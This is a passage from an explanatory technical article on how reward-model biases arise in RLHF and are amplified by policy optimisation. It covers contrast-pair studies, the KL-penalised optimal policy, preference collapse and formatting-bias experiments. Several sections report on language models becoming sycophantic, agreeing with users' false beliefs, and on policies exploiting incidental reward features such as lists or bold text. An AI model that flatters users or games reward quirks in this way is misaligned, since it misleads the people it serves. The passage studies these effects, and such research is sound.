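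One method divides each reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the answer, and a prompt-related part. To separate them, it calculates the gap in total reward between two answers under many prompts, giving more weight to prompts likely to produce those answers. The prompt-free gap is the number that, when subtracted from every total gap, makes the average predicted preference 50%. For example, if two equally likely prompts give gaps of 2 and 1, the prompt-free gap is 1.5, and the prompts account for only 0.5 in either direction. If the gaps are 1.5 and −1.5, the prompt-free gap is zero and each gap comes entirely from the prompt. When the prompts that go with an answer are all alike, the total reward hardly varies between them, so nearly all of it can be prompt-free.

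To see prompt-free reward develop, Mao and colleagues built a dataset in which the longer answer won 80% of the time. With ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly in favour of the longer answer, while the prompt-related gap grew more slowly. They then postponed training on pairs that already had a large prompt-free gap, so the model trained more on pairs where the shorter answer won. This raised its average RewardBench score from 50.6 to 55.8.

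In a second experiment, they made the preferred answer depend on the prompt. They copied some comparisons, added an instruction to the prompt to be as short or as long as possible, and reversed the verdict so that the rejected answer won. A model that uses the prompt can learn both verdicts, but ordinary training produced a strong prompt-free preference for the answers that had originally lost, because length alone predicted the winner of the added comparisons. The model averaged 46.4 on RewardBench, compared with 52.0 for a model trained only on the original data. Postponing pairs with large prompt-free gaps raised the average to 51.6. Adding prompts that call for different answers may therefore not be enough to make a reward model use the prompt if an easier rule still fits most of the data.

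The division assumes that the reward is the sum of its two parts, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit every model. They use the division to choose training examples and don't treat the prompt-related part as a corrected score. *RRM* (2024) describes the same fault as a failure to distinguish contextual signals from "context-free artifacts", and adds constructed training examples to correct it. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a separate decoder to check whether an answer reflects its prompt, and tests this approach on answers rewritten in a different style with the same facts.

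Reward models for mathematics behave differently. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained to predict whether a solution is correct, not which answer a rater prefers. In one test, a small Llama model solved 24.8% of problems on its own and 35.2% when a reward model chose the best of eight attempts. Deleting the question from the reward model's input lowered the result only to 32.2%. Replacing the question with one from another problem lowered it to 24.0%, so the reward model no longer helped.

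These reward models still worked without the question, probably because a worked solution repeats most of the question's numbers, but a mismatched question did affect them. Deleting the prompt and swapping it are therefore different tests, and a model that works without a prompt may still depend heavily on the prompt it gets.

### Five features in isolation

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models score answers higher simply for their length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature. They took the questions for length, structure and jargon from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy they generated questions that expressed an opinion, and for vagueness they used questions about research on language processing.

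The researchers needed contrast pairs, two answers that differ in one feature and little else. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 comparisons. On average they preferred the version with the added feature in more than 60% of pairs, but the rate varied widely by feature. They chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, the longer one 60.1% and the one with jargon 47.5%.

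People chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did, so a high figure isn't necessarily a fault. Jargon is a clearer case of bias. The reward models chose it less than half the time, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at 12.6%, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. When the researchers asked three commercial language models to judge the pairs directly, the models chose the sycophantic version 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

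To look for a cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. If nothing else differed between the answers, a reward model trained on these comparisons would learn to score structured answers 0.64 higher and answers with jargon 0.18 higher. The researchers also found that the correlation between each feature and the choices made on the contrast pairs averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

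The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify slight patterns in their training data. Part of the apparent amplification comes from counting only which answer scores higher, not by how much. If two answers differ only in that one has a list, and the list adds 0.64 to the reward, the answer with the list scores higher every time, even though the model predicts that only 65.5% of raters would choose it. A figure of 89.5% on contrast pairs can therefore arise even if the model doesn't exaggerate the pattern in its data. However, the counting method can't explain why the average correlations have opposite signs.

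Jargon fits the troubleshooting example best. Raters slightly favoured it in the training data, where it may have come with more expert answers, but rejected it about four times in five when it was the main difference between two answers. The training data explain the preference for vagueness less well. Vagueness correlated with raters' choices about as strongly in the Skywork sample as in the contrast pairs, yet the reward models favoured vague answers far more than people did. The paper's own example of a vague answer works through a series of headed topics, so part of this preference may be for structure. The study didn't train reward models with and without a given pattern in the data, as experiments that inject a formatting bias do, so it can't establish where any of the preferences came from.

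The human samples are small, and with 100 pairs, a figure near 40% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Three of the authors labelled the vagueness pairs because these required specialist knowledge. The raters also disagreed often. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as ⅔, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. After the researchers dropped ties and three-way splits, the raters scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, both below that average. Some of the conflict between reward models and people on these two features must therefore be noise in the human verdicts.

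Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases by retraining. They found Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner as the winner. Each reward model trained on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, with some ordinary comparisons added for structure and jargon. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while RewardBench scores hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from two features:

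| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the intervals for vagueness and jargon exclude zero. The reward models' preference for structure was already about as strong as people's, and their preference for sycophancy was weaker, so training against these features made both preferences too weak. Training on 1,500 pairs that together covered length, jargon and vagueness reduced the preference for jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure. The preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human figure of 33.7%.

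The retraining pairs don't isolate the feature, because the losing answer was already worse before GPT-4o changed it. They can still work by reversing the usual correlation. In the troubleshooting example, suppose developers add pairs in which correct prose beats a wrong list 80% of the time. The old pairs require a + b = 1.39 and the new ones a − b = 1.39, so a must be 1.39 and b must be 0. But Bharadwaj and colleagues labelled the altered answer the loser every time, without asking raters. If correct prose always wins in the new pairs, no finite value of a − b is large enough, and training pushes b below zero. This may be why the models overcorrected on structure. The models could also have learned to penalise traces of GPT-4o's rewriting, a danger ByteDance Seed describes, because GPT-4o rewrote only the losing answers.

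### Following a stated preference

People don't always want the same style, so a reward model also has to change how it ranks answers when the prompt asks for a different style. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and organisation. Another model then wrote four versions of the prompt, each making a different answer the most suitable. For example, one task asks what armed robbery is. The terse, formal answer best suits a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, and the long, casual one best suits a prompt from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

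Each answer is right for one version of the prompt and wrong for the other three, so the test measures how much a reward model uses the prompt. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers the same way every time. It would pick the right answer 25% of the time and get 50% of the pairwise comparisons right, however well it judged general quality.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best pairwise accuracy, 69.97%, and chose the right answer out of four 49.16% of the time. A general language model with 235 billion parameters, which ranked all four answers at once, did best on that harder task, with 49.27%. These models clearly use the prompt, but they still choose the wrong answer out of four about half the time. One DPO-trained model, used as an implicit reward model, scored 55.38% on pairs and 31.07% on sets of four, little better than a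 model that ignores the prompt. A conventional reward model from the same family, Tülu 3, scored 62.68% and 39.26%.

Each version of the prompt also had two paraphrases. The best Skywork model ranked the four answers identically under all three wordings 57.95% of the time, compared with only 16.34% for the 235-billion-parameter model. Consistency means little without accuracy, since a model whose rankings did not depend on the prompt would score 100%.

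Language models wrote all the answers and the tailored prompts, and the researchers inspected a random 20% of the data by hand. They report no human score, so it's unclear how close to 100% a careful person would get. The prompts also describe the situation or the style in some detail, so the differences in style may be clearer than in ordinary use. For example, someone who asks for a letter of condolence is unlikely to add that it shouldn't be a numbered list.

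## Why policy optimisation enlarges a small bias in the reward

The reward model trained on troubleshooting prompts adds 0.69 points to any answer with a list, even a letter of condolence. Suppose the language model puts lists in 5% of such letters before reinforcement learning. The reward model predicts that two raters in three would prefer the letter with the list, so a policy that matched this prediction would use lists in 67% of letters. With β at 0.1, the policy that maximises the training objective uses them in 98%. The objective itself causes the increase from 67% to 98%, without any further error in the reward model.

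### The best policy under the KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is the sum over all possible answers of

π(y) · [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) is the same as β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into

−β · π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

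π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know the form of π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists were using it by 2007, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

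*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference policy is the prior over answers and exp(r/β) is the evidence. When β is small, even a small difference in reward counts as very strong evidence.

Z cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. If a feature adds d points and the rest of the score varies in the same way with and without it, then

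new odds of the feature = old odds × exp(d/β)

Because 0.69 is ln 2, the multiplier for lists is 2 raised to the power 1/β. The starting odds are 5 to 95.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Letters with lists | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9.5% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 17% | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 63% | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 98% | 2.85 |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.)

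*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so the β in the last row is at the high end, where optimisation is gentlest. Some developers use much lower values. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with β at 0.001, a reward gap of only 0.1 points between two answers that were equally likely before optimisation makes one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

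These values of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Training a reward model for too long keeps widening its score differences, so the same β permits stronger optimisation.

### Why the penalty does so little

The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near its starting point, is too small to prevent the rise from 5% to 98%. The divergence is only about 2.9 nats, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.29 points per letter, less than the 0.65-point rise in average reward.

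Raising the rate to 100% would increase the divergence only a little more. A policy that always includes a list in its letters, when the reference policy did so 5% of the time, and is otherwise unchanged, has a divergence of ln 20, or 3.0 nats. This habit can't add more than that, however long the letter is. In a letter of 300 tokens, it averages 0.01 nats per token. The penalty measures how improbable the new answers are under the reference policy, and a letter with a list isn't very improbable, because the reference policy already writes one in twenty that way.

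Rare improvements incur a much larger penalty. Suppose one letter in 10,000 contains an unusually apt and comforting thought, and that the reward model gives this 0.69 points too. Always writing such letters would mean a KL divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. At β = 0.1 that is a penalty of 0.92 points, which is more than the 0.69 gained. The best policy multiplies the odds of such a letter by the same 1,024, so only 9% of its letters contain the thought. The two features have the same reward but end up at 98% and 9%, purely because one was more common to begin with.

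GX-Chen and colleagues express this as a break-even rule. A rarer answer becomes as likely as a more common one when its reward exceeds the other's by β times the difference between the logarithms of their reference probabilities. At β = 0.1, letters with lists become as likely as letters without them when their reward is higher by 0.1 × ln 19, or 0.29 points. With a larger difference in reward, most letters contain lists.

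Best-of-n has no β, but it also amplifies the bias. If the language model draws 16 letters, each with a 5% chance of containing a list, and any letter with a list beats every letter without one, the chance that the user gets a list is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. This is close to a worst case. If the letters also differ in quality by several points, a bonus of 0.69 changes which letter wins only when the scores are otherwise close, so the rate is lower.

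### How PPO approaches this policy

PPO never calculates π* directly. It gets closer by sampling answers and adjusting their probabilities, and the letters of condolence show how.

Suppose a batch contains 512 letters that are equally good apart from the lists that about 26 of them have. The average letter scores 0.03 points more than a letter without a list. If the value model predicts this average correctly, a letter with a list has an advantage of about +0.66 and one without has an advantage of about −0.03, so the update makes lists more likely.

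The penalty grows as lists become more common. When half the letters contain lists and β is 0.1, each letter with a list receives a penalty of 0.23 points, and each letter without one gains 0.06 because the policy writes it less often than the reference policy. This reduces the lead for lists from 0.69 to 0.40. When 90% of letters contain lists, the lead is 0.18. At 98.2%, the penalty for letters with lists is 0.298 and the bonus for letters without them is 0.395, and together they cancel the original lead of 0.693. Neither kind of letter then has an advantage, so the average update is zero.

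The apt thought does worse in practice than its 9% optimum suggests. It starts in only one in 10,000 letters, so a batch of 512 has a 5% chance of containing an example, and PPO can't reinforce something it hasn't sampled. The average update is also weaker for a rare feature. If a share p of answers has a feature that adds d to the reward, the feature adds pd to the average reward, and the slope of pd with respect to the feature's log-odds is p(1 − p)d. This slope is 0.0475d for lists, which start at 5%, and about 0.0001d for the thought. The initial push towards lists is therefore about 475 times as strong, and lists may be nearly universal before PPO has sampled many examples of the thought.

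The reward itself may also favour common features. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that raters prefer answers to which the base model already assigns high probability, even among equally correct ones. A reward model that estimated their preferences perfectly would still have this bias. If the reward model adds 0.1 points for each nat of log-probability under the reference policy, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy's probabilities are proportional to the square of the reference probabilities when the rest of the reward is equal. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a conventional phrase over a fresher one would become 16 to 1.

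GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a small artificial problem with two good answers. One had a reward of 1.0. The other had a reward of 0.75 but was about seven times as likely under the reference policy. The formula predicts that the policy will switch from the likelier answer to the better one when β falls below 0.132. In their runs, the switch happened somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

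In actual language model training, PPO usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so the share of lists ends up between 5% and 98%. Samples are noisy, the value model's estimates contain errors, and the network can't adjust each prompt's answers independently, because the same weights produce them all. The reward gap may also change as the policy starts writing letters unlike any in the reward model's training data.

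Other algorithms have somewhat different optimal policies. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, some implementations of GRPO may have estimated the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's answers instead of the trained policy's. Under their formula for that case, lists would still rise from 5% to 86% of answers at β = 0.1. If developers turn off the KL penalty, as many do when training models to reason, the policy that maximises reward gives only the highest-scoring answer, and lists keep spreading until training stops or every sampled answer is a list.

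### When a feature grows

So far the list has been worth a fixed number of points with everything else equal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop that assumption. Their example is agreement with a user's false belief, but their first result covers any measurable property g of an answer. They use β for the strength of optimisation, the inverse of its meaning here. With β as the weight of the penalty, their theorem is

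average of g under π* − average of g under π_ref = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the reference policy's answers, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same answers. For lists at β = 0.1, the covariance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 1,023, or 48.6, and Z is 52.15. Dividing the covariance by Z gives a rise in the rate of 93 percentage points, as in the table.

The theorem applies even when the reward model doesn't respond to g. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a base model that tends to sound confident when it is correct. Suppose half its answers are correct, and it sounds confident in 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Optimising for a reward that depends only on correctness, with β = 0.1, makes nearly all the answers correct and raises the share of confident ones from 60% to 80%.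 This share rises because confident answers were more often correct, so their average reward was higher.

For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the theorem reduces to comparing two averages. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the feature and m₀ the average among answers without it. Policy optimisation multiplies the odds of the feature by m₁/m₀, so the feature becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

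When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in the feature's rate is approximately

p(1 − p) · (reward gap) / β

Under weak optimisation, a feature spreads if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it, which is the mean-gap condition. For lists, the approximation is close at β = 1, where it gives 8.3% and the true figure is 9.5%, but far too low at β = 0.1, where it gives 38% and the true figure is 98%.

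Strong optimisation can even reverse the direction of the shift, because exponential averages depend heavily on the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example like the following. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores 1. Of the answers that correct the user, 99% score 0 and the other 1%, which are exceptionally good, score 3. Agreeing answers therefore score 0.97 points higher on average. If half the reference policy's answers agree, then at β = 1 the share that agree rises to 70%. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.2, it falls below 1% because the few excellent corrections outweigh all the other answers.

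A reward model may favour corrections on average but give very high scores to a few answers that agree with the user, and strong optimisation will find those answers. A favourable average on a test set therefore doesn't guarantee that a heavily optimised policy will behave well.

For best-of-n, Shapira and colleagues prove an exact counterpart:

change in the average of g = n · Cov(g, U^(n−1))

U is the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. With 16 draws, an answer at the 95th percentile (U = 0.95) becomes about 7.4 times as likely, while one at the median (U = 0.5) becomes about 1/2,000 as likely. A feature becomes more common if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers.

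### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in favour of agreement to comparisons between one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or two corrections, can't show which kind raters prefer.

The rater-bias statistic, B, is the average of the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)) over all mixed pairs, where P is the proportion of raters who would choose the agreeing answer in a given pair. If two in three raters would choose the agreeing answer in every pair, B is 0.69. The reward gap equals B if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model has unlimited data.

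B is an average of log-odds, not a win rate, so counting how often raters prefer a feature may give the wrong sign for B. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but B is −0.09 and the reward gap slightly favours corrections.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. If raters' true probabilities and the model's predictions for mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are wrong by ε on average, the reward gap is at least

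B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If the probabilities are between 10% and 90%, an average error of one percentage point can lower the gap by at most 0.11. Larger errors can reverse its sign. Shapira and colleagues constructed an example with four answers that violates the model, and in it B is +0.32 but the gap is −0.07.

They suggest two reasons why B might be positive for false beliefs. Raters may find an agreeable answer kinder or more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, people who rate answers to their own prompts should produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do. They didn't test this conjecture.

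### Testing the predicted direction

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from a sycophancy benchmark to measure how often a gap arises. In some prompts, the user added a wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

A language model generated 128 answers to each prompt. A hidden instruction told it to support the user in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, scored all the answers.

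The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of them. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on how large the score gaps are, how often the policy already agrees on each prompt, and which prompts it gets.

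They then sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to a different language model. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. This is fairly good evidence for the predicted direction, because the answers that determined the sign came from other models. They also report that the second model was more sycophantic after PPO than before. This is weaker evidence because they used a ready-made model and didn't vary the reward or β.

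The gaps may not be due to agreement alone. The two hidden instructions probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may favour an encouraging or assertive style. They didn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the prompts are also odd tests of sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't a false belief. Because they made half the answers agree by design, the test measures the direction of the gap but not how often a policy would agree without instructions. That rate also helps determine how much agreement can grow.

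### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary optimum π*. They prove that there is exactly one, and that ordinary training reaches it if developers subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer to such a prompt. With β as the weight of the KL penalty,

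λ = max(0, β ln(m₁/m₀))

If agreement adds a fixed 0.69 points and everything else is equal, λ is 0.69 and the correction removes the bonus exactly. In the example with the few excellent corrections, the average reward gap is 0.97, but λ is 0.83 at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 0.2. Subtracting the average gap would therefore penalise agreement too heavily, by an amount that depends on β.

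The correction only restores the original rate of agreement, so any sycophancy in the reference policy remains. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so the proposed alternative is a single λ that holds the average rate steady.

They didn't train a policy with this correction. That would require a classifier that detects agreement, including implied agreement, and a way to know which users' beliefs are false. Training would then reward agreement that the classifier misses. They cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n, but it is not yet known whether the minimal version preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder penalty.

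### Preference collapse

The same exponential makes the policy nearly certain to give an answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, called the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse". In their example, 51% of raters prefer one of two answers. Even if the reward model reproduces that split perfectly, a policy that maximises the reward without a KL penalty will always give the majority's answer.

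The penalty reduces this effect, but often only slightly. Slocum and colleagues show that with two possible answers, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times s^(1/β), where s is the share of raters who prefer that answer. The table applies this formula to two answers that start out equally likely.

| Raters who prefer A | Policy gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
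|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically always |

The policy reproduces the raters' split only if β = 1 and the reference policy is neutral. Xiao and colleagues point out that the policy inherits any imbalance in the reference policy. If raters are evenly divided between suggestions of coffee and tea, but the reference policy suggests tea nine times in ten, the best policy also suggests tea nine times in ten at any β.

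They found that for pairs of answers sampled from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference policy usually gave one answer almost all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's predicted preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length explains part of this, because every extra token makes an exact text less likely. The measurement exaggerates how one-sided the policy is in ways that matter to users, because two answers can have very different probabilities as exact texts and still express the same view in the same style.

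Slocum and colleagues trained a model with DPO on Anthropic's public comparisons, then asked it for short stories about a doctor and a close relative. The stories often used the same name for the doctor. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that, as DPO training went on, the implicit reward increasingly favoured answers that matched majority opinion. On comparisons that represented the minority's view, it scored the rejected answer above the preferred one by a growing margin.

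Collapse isn't always a fault. If 80% of raters choose the correct repair for a router, users still want the correct repair every time, not four times in five. Slocum and colleagues note that much of the disagreement in Anthropic's public comparisons is probably noise, in which case favouring the majority removes it. Collapse isn't inevitable either, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the texts they are meant to resemble.

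The proposed remedies change the penalty. Slocum and colleagues divide the KL divergence into two terms. One, weighted by α, rewards varied answers, and the other, weighted by β, keeps answers plausible under the reference policy. When α = β, this is the usual objective. Setting α to 1 makes the policy follow the split in raters' preferences, adjusted for the reference policy. In their experiments, their method gave more varied answers for the same loss of quality than sampling from an ordinary DPO model at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities of individual tokens. Quality still fell when α was high, and an intermediate value worked best.

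Xiao and colleagues also add a term that rewards variety, but their first version made OPT-1.3B produce mostly meaningless text. They fixed this by applying the term only where the reference policy gave the text a high enough probability. The gap between the policy's preferences and the reward model's was then 29% smaller on Llama-2-7B and 41% smaller on OPT-1.3B than with ordinary PPO.

These methods make a policy match the reward model more closely, which helps when the reward model reflects a real disagreement. They help much less when the reward model wrongly favours an incidental feature. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the share of condolence letters containing lists would still rise from 5% to 60%, because the reward model wrongly predicts that two in three raters want lists in them.

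*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not change. Its proposed remedy divides each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome. This makes outcomes occur roughly in proportion to their rewards, so it also relies on the rewards being correct.

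### When a habit does not grow

If answers with and without a feature get the same reward, the formula keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment where one of two equally rewarded answers started out 15 times as likely as the other and stayed that way. A check that gives every correct solution 1 point therefore does not directly favour correct solutions with lists. Lists can still become more common if the reference policy's solutions are more often correct when they contain one.

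A feature also can't become more common if the reference policy's samples never vary in it. Either every letter already has a list, or none does and no sample can receive the bonus. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, noting that if a model gives the same factual answer whatever the user believes, there is little agreement to amplify. A very rare feature also stays rare at moderate values of β. A phrase that appears in one letter in a million and adds 0.69 points to the reward would reach only 0.1% of letters at β = 0.1.

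Weak optimisation limits the growth of every feature, including the ones developers want. At β = 1, the frequency of lists rises from 5% to 9.5%, but an improvement in substance that starts equally rare and earns 1.39 points reaches only 17%. At β = 0.5, the improvement reaches 46% and lists reach 17%. At β = 0.1, both exceed 98%, and the policy no longer reflects that the improvement earned twice as much reward as lists.

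## Experiments that follow a pattern from the comparisons to the policy

The exponential formula predicts how much a given reward gap will change a policy, but it can't show that a particular set of comparisons caused the gap. To test that, researchers have to deliberately change the comparisons, train a reward model on them, train a policy against that reward model, and count how often the pattern appears at each stage. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this for lists and bold text in *From Lists to Emojis*.

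### A few hundred comparisons

The researchers started from UltraFeedback and kept 71,600 pairs of answers whose ratings differed by more than one point. They then removed the pairs that contained the formats under study, so the remaining data held no direct evidence about them. To create a bias, they paired answers that contained a list with copies stripped of the list formatting, and labelled the original the winner. They did the same for bold text. They trained each reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one pass, and tested each format on 200 contrast pairs.

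| Biased comparisons added | Reward model prefers the list | Reward model prefers the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not reported |

With 200 pairs, these figures have margins of error of up to seven points, so the 57.5% for bold text is barely distinguishable from no preference. The rise to 88% is far too large to be due to chance.

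An addition of 0.7% is about 500 comparisons, or a little over 200 if the 71,600 include the pairs that Zhang and colleagues removed. Although few, these comparisons are all the evidence the reward model gets about lists. In the troubleshooting example, the increase in score was split between correctness and lists. Here the two answers differ only in the list, and the one with the list always wins, so every comparison raises the score for lists. The same 500 pairs would probably have less effect in an ordinary dataset, where answers with lists sometimes lose.

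### From the reward model to the policy

In the first policy experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts. A reward model scored the answers, and DPO (β = 0.1) trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran this with four reward models: a baseline and three biased towards lists, bold text or both. When bold-text comparisons were added to the reward model's training data, the resulting policy used more bold text than the policy trained with the baseline reward model. Since only about 1–2% of the training comparisons differed between reward models, this is good evidence that those comparisons caused the difference.

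The policy also used both formats more when optimised against the baseline reward, even though both had been removed from the comparisons used to train that reward. The small preference for bold text may explain part of this. Under Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem, the increase could also have occurred because answers with these formats were more thorough and scored well for that.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used both formats heavily, so the researchers switched to a model that had learned only from example answers and hardly ever used bold text. They trained it on 60,000 prompts against the reward model with both biases and compared three methods. Offline DPO sampled all its answers from the starting model. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000 and sampled new answers from the current policy in each round. PPO sampled from the current policy throughout.

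| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

The methods that sampled new answers during training amplified the bias more because they had more biased answers to reinforce as training went on. If each answer from the starting model has a 0.37% chance of containing bold text, only 1.8% of prompts will have even one such answer among five. Offline DPO can learn about bold text directly only from those prompts, however long it trains. Iterative DPO was about as biased after its first round as offline DPO was at the end. If 4.2% of answers now contain bold text, 19% of prompts in the next round will have at least one such answer, ten times as many as before.

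Fresh sampling should increase lists less than bold text, because lists were already common. At a starting rate of 27%, about 79% of prompts have some answers with lists and some without. Consistent with this, PPO produced five times as much bold text as offline DPO but only slightly more lists.

The methods also differed in how strongly they penalised change from the reference policy. Iterative DPO reset that policy after each round, so the penalty didn't count changes made in earlier rounds. Under the exponential formula, three such rounds at β = 0.1 multiply the odds of a feature as much as one round at β = 0.033. PPO started with β at 0.01, where a reward gap of 0.04 points can raise the share of answers with bold text from 0.4% to more than 16%. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the sampling and the penalty separately, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

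Best-of-n had a milder effect. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers and the reward model was biased towards both formats, bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and lists from 57.1% to 64.4% as n increased.

AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model to compare a policy's answers with another model's, and adjusts the result for answer length. Every trained policy improved a great deal on it. But when Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on their contrast pairs, it preferred bold text 89.5% of the time and lists 75.8%, counting ties as half. Some of the improvement may therefore come from formatting. PPO's win rate nearly tripled while its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76.9% to 73.6%, although iterative DPO's accuracy rose to 80.5%.

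### Deleting the format or giving it a separate score

Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair a reward model trained on the original comparisons, which included formatted answers. The simplest repair was to delete every pair in which either answer contained a list or bold text, but this removed 57% of the data.

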